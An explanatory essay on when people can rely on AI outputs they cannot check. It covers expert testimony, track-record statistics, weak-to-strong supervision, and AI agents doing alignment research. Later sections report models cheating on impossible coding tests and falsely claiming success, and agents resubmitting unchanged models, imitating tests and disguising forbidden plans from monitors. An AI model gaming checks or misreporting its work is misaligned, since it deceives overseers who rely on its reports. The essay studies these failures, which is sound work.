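Hardwig argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who diagnoses herself after reading a little about her illness will usually do worse than one who accepts her doctor's diagnosis. She can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether they are good. Hardwig accepts that she can reasonably refuse to defer if she has reason to think the doctor is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

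Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured about 300,000 events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not know how the team got a given number in the paper. If knowing something requires having all the evidence for it, nobody knows this result. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things second-hand or the group knows something that none of its members knows.

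His argument requires a chain of trust that ends with somebody who has the evidence, and with an AI system there may be no such person. A doctor normally examines a patient before making a diagnosis, but a chatbot can write a convincing summary of a document it failed to open. Goldman (2001) gives a similar example in *Experts*. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describing the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

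### What a novice can go on

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman thinks that it need not be. A novice who has to choose between two experts can consider:

- the arguments that each expert offers
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
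- their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can learn something from how two experts debate. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves many unanswered. He warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. They are even poorer signs in an AI system, which can write fluently on almost any subject and reply to almost any objection. In the experiments on human feedback, training made models argue more consistently for wrong answers. A rival system could expose some bad arguments in a debate if it is capable enough to find the flaws.

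Credentials depend on somebody else's checks. An AI system's credentials are mostly test scores and evaluators' reports. An examiner can assume that a candidate who passes a hard medical exam also has the ordinary competence the exam doesn't test. This assumption is less safe for an AI system, which may do well on hard questions and still fail at something a student would find easy.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers also have a financial interest in how well their systems seem to perform. If a system's training rewarded approval, its answers may lean towards what people like to hear, even if the system itself doesn't want anything.

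### Agreement between copies

Goldman uses probability to show why counting experts can mislead. Let *H* mean that a claim is true, *X* that one adviser believes it, and *Y* that another adviser believes it too. Hearing the first opinion multiplies the odds of *H* by P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*). Hearing the second opinion as well multiplies them again by

P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

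A guru's blind follower is certain to agree with the guru, whether the guru is right or wrong. The follower's agreement is therefore no further evidence for the guru's claim, even though the follower is right exactly as often as the guru. A second adviser's agreement supports a claim only if the adviser is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose an adviser believes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the receiver initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The table uses invented figures for a second adviser who agrees.

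| Second adviser | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| Independent and equally good | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Another copy of the same AI model | 96% | 80% | 91.5% |
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Asking several copies of a model the same question helps catch random mistakes. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake in one run out of ten, comparing a few runs will usually expose it. But if the model learned a wrong definition in training, every copy will repeat it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems may also share data and training methods, which could make their mistakes more alike than those of human researchers.

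In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies to Goldman that opinions which depend on each other can sometimes add weight. For example, if followers chose their guru carefully, their choice would be evidence that the guru is reliable. Copies of a model don't choose which model to agree with, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

### What a clean record proves

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one occurs. Someone who has seen an astronomer make many such predictions correctly can recognise her expertise without sharing it.

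Suppose a receiver picks 300 of a system's outputs at random, has each one checked, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at the same confidence. She would need about 3,000 error-free outputs to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

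The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If she got the 300 outputs by asking ten questions thirty times each, and the system gave the same answer to each question every time, she has only ten results and the limit is about 26%.

It also assumes that the checkers would notice every error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 2%. If they catch a tenth, the limit is about 10%. The sample sets no limit on the kinds of error they never notice.

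Whether a 1% limit on errors is low enough depends on what the outputs are for. A tourist can accept one mistranslated dish in every hundred on a menu. A bank that uses a system to approve 10,000 payments a day could face 100 mistakes a day within that limit. A system's track record may also stop applying after an update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for the kind of outputs the receiver sampled. If a tenth of her future questions are of a harder kind that the system gets wrong half the time, its overall error rate will be 5.9%, even if it gets only 1% of the rest wrong.

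### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

A receiver can build a record of a system's accuracy only on tasks that somebody can check, and these tend to be shorter than other tasks and to have agreed answers. Developers can also find and correct a system's mistakes on checkable tasks, so training removes the mistakes that people notice but may leave others.

Systems may also behave differently on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible. If a task were only very difficult, they might believe a false report of success.

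Even from a perfect record, a receiver cannot tell whether a system reports what it knows or predicts what people will believe. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way to study this with existing models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a weak model stood in for human supervisors and a strong model for a future system more capable than they are. The weak model labelled examples, including many it got wrong, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. If the strong model merely copied its supervisor, it would be no more accurate. They measured how much better it did with the "performance gap recovered":

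(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time. If the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% of the time when trained on correct labels, the method recovers half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, simple training on the smaller model's labels recovered roughly half of the gap between the smaller model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Encouraging GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the smaller model's labels raised this to nearly 80%. But simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also noted that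 future systems may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated the smaller model's mistakes. Their models may also have benefited from training on text in which people had already answered similar questions.

The experiment showed that a system can learn to be more accurate than its supervisor. But the researchers needed correct labels to measure the gap, so the experiment did not give a receiver a way to confirm that this has happened.

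The same applies to a later study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. According to *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a set of notes on the study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days for $18,000, while two human experts had recovered 23% in seven days. However, the agents were working towards a score that depended on known answers. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports that Anthropic worries about "alien science", meaning valid results that people can't easily verify.

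### Trusting a reliable process

Scientists already rely on computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this practice in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher can justifiably believe a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. She does not have to understand each step. They name four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

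- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements
- checks that the results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- a history of success and failure with similar simulations
- the judgement of experts.

It can be reasonable to rely on an AI weather forecast one cannot check when it is issued. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. AIFS learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and nobody can fully trace how it arrives at a forecast. But each forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather, so a model that forecasts for thousands of places every day builds up a long record within a year.

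The record is weaker evidence about forecasts of rare events. In a 2025 study of another AI weather model, FourCastNet, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from the training data. With only weaker storms to learn from, the model could not accurately forecast category 5 hurricanes. It did better when the researchers removed the strong storms from only one part of the tropics, which suggests that it could use what it had learned from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another.

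This is an instance of an older objection to reliabilism, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. Any result can be described as coming from many different processes. One forecast might be called the output of AIFS, of AIFS forecasting a hurricane, or of AIFS forecasting a hurricane stronger than any in its training data. Each process can have a different error rate, and reliabilism has no rule for deciding which one counts.

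The past cases most like the receiver's own are usually the best guide to a model's reliability, but the more narrowly she describes her case, the fewer of them there are. Suppose a model has made 3,000 independent forecasts without a serious error, and ten of them were for exceptional storms. At 95% confidence, the whole record limits its rate of serious error to about 0.1%, but the record for exceptional storms limits it only to about 26%. A receiver who faces an exceptional storm should use the second figure unless she has another reason to think the model treats all storms alike. That reason would probably have to come from an expert, so she would be relying on testimony again.

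### Is checking easier than producing?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making more powerful systems safe. People have long disputed whether they could rely on that work.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if an AI's output is powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, people cannot check it before using it. A system that is better than people in some field considers options they would not think of, and they cannot foresee all the effects of what it proposes. He argued that they could foresee them all only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field.

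Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano both hold that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Leike's examples, from 2022, include mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check, sports in which spectators can see who is winning, and smartphones that buyers can compare but not build. Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, appealed to experience in research and development, where he thinks verifying an idea is nearly always much easier than coming up with it. *What Success Might Look Like* makes the same case with consumers, who often notice when a product doesn't work without knowing how to make it.

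John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denied that this holds in general, because products can have faults that their buyers don't notice. His best-known example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows air out of the window and so draws warm air into the house from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good reviews. Christiano thought Wentworth had exaggerated how much cooling such machines lose, but most buyers don't measure that loss.

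Computer programs show more clearly that an output can be harder to check than to produce. Anyone can write a program that never stops by telling it to repeat one step forever. But Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Someone who receives a long program from a stranger may therefore find it much harder to check than the stranger found it to write. A helpful sender can make checking easier by choosing a simple program or sending a proof with it.

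Checking an output may be too hard even if it is easier than producing one. Suppose human experts would need 1,000 years of work to produce a plan and ten years to check it. Checking would take a hundredth of the work, but an AI system might produce a new plan every day. Leike and Christiano could be right that checking is easier than producing, and Yudkowsky could still be right that people could not check the outputs that matter most. Neither side has shown how hard those outputs would be to check, partly because nobody has such an output to examine.

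### Judging the work or the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, though most real evaluations do both. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book or ask who wrote it and how.

This distinction bears on a simple argument for optimism. If people could solve the alignment problem without AI, they must be able to recognise a good solution, so they should also be able to recognise one that an AI system produces. Carlsmith points out that people who judge a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, so they would have to examine its work more carefully. He adds that researchers already disagree about which human-written alignment research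 is good.

He is more hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can test than about conceptual research, which people can assess mainly by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, AI agents could run thousands of experiments on how to detect dishonest systems.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, think that such a plan could fail even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers can't measure directly whether a powerful system is safe, because they can't put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. Their judgement may be systematically wrong, and agents that learned from human judgement would repeat its mistakes.

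Combining good results can also lead to a bad conclusion. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, and a system is dangerous only if all five are. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all mislead when it is, the chance is at least 1 in 20. The uncertainty reported for each study may be correct, and the error arises only when somebody multiplies the figures as if the studies were independent.

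Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has often recovered from mistakes of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, before later experiments and theory led the field to abandon the idea. The correction took decades, but the delay did no great harm. If people wrongly concluded that a powerful system was safe, they might release it before anybody found the mistake.

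### AI agents that do safety research

Experiments on this question have begun. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced faults such as political bias in language models. A much broader test, run in August and reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

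Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a new method, trained the model with it for about half an hour and then sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which tests the program used but not the test questions.

A new method's score on each test was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The program combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scored 90%, 60% and 0% would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 50%. This made it harder to succeed by doing well on only one test.

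For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved on the original model in a further test that the agents did not know about. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for the most part, to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When agents worked towards only one test, their methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

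Monitoring found that the agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods the study reported came from those attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests, and some disguised a forbidden plan. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both approved the agents' code beforehand and confirmed suspected violations afterwards. The agents ran on the same model, so the reviewer may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

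In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system can therefore help correct a stronger one, at least when they are close in capability and someone has already listed the faults.

The study supports Leike and Christiano for problems that people can measure. People already had tests for each fault, so they could judge the agents' new methods by their results. Chen and colleagues chose these problems for that reason, and say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training. The experiment does not address Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns outputs for which no such tests exist.

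### What the receiver can do

A receiver who cannot check an output can refuse it, ask for a certificate, try it in small steps, or rely on the source.

A receiver who refuses to rely on outputs she can't check avoids their errors but loses the benefit of the correct ones. It is also not always possible to avoid an unchecked choice. A landowner who rejects her adviser's choice between two tree species must plant the other one or leave the hillside bare, and she can't check that either option is better. Refusing makes most sense when doing nothing is safe and acting on a wrong output would be disastrous.

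A certificate is the best option where one exists, because the receiver needs to trust the source much less. However, providing one may take the sender a great deal of extra work, and training a system to give checkable answers can make it less accurate. Many outputs, such as forecasts and judgements of fairness, have no certificate. Even where there is one, the receiver may need experts to confirm that it certifies the right claim, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

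A receiver can check part of an output by trying it in small, reversible steps. A doctor can start a patient on a low dose and watch for side effects, and a company can give new software to 1% of its customers first. This takes time, and the steps have to resemble full use. A low dose may not reveal harm that appears only after ten years, and a system that behaves well with little power may behave differently with more.

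Relying on the source is quick and often the only practical choice. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, relying on a correct output would benefit the receiver by *G* and relying on an incorrect one would harm her by *L*. Relying on the output is worthwhile on average if the probability that it is correct is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, she needs to be more than 90% sure that the output is correct. If *L* is 999 times *G*, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure, and a record of 300 outputs without an error is not enough to make her that sure.

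People who rely on a source will miss some of its errors, and those errors can spread further when many people rely on the same AI system. If a thousand landowners all consult one system that is wrong about the future climate, they may all plant the wrong tree, whereas with separate advisers they would make different mistakes.

The landowner can combine these options by following the advice on most of the hillside and planting a tenth of it with the other species. She loses a little timber if the adviser is right and limits the damage if he is wrong. In either case, her grandchildren will be able to compare the two plantings.
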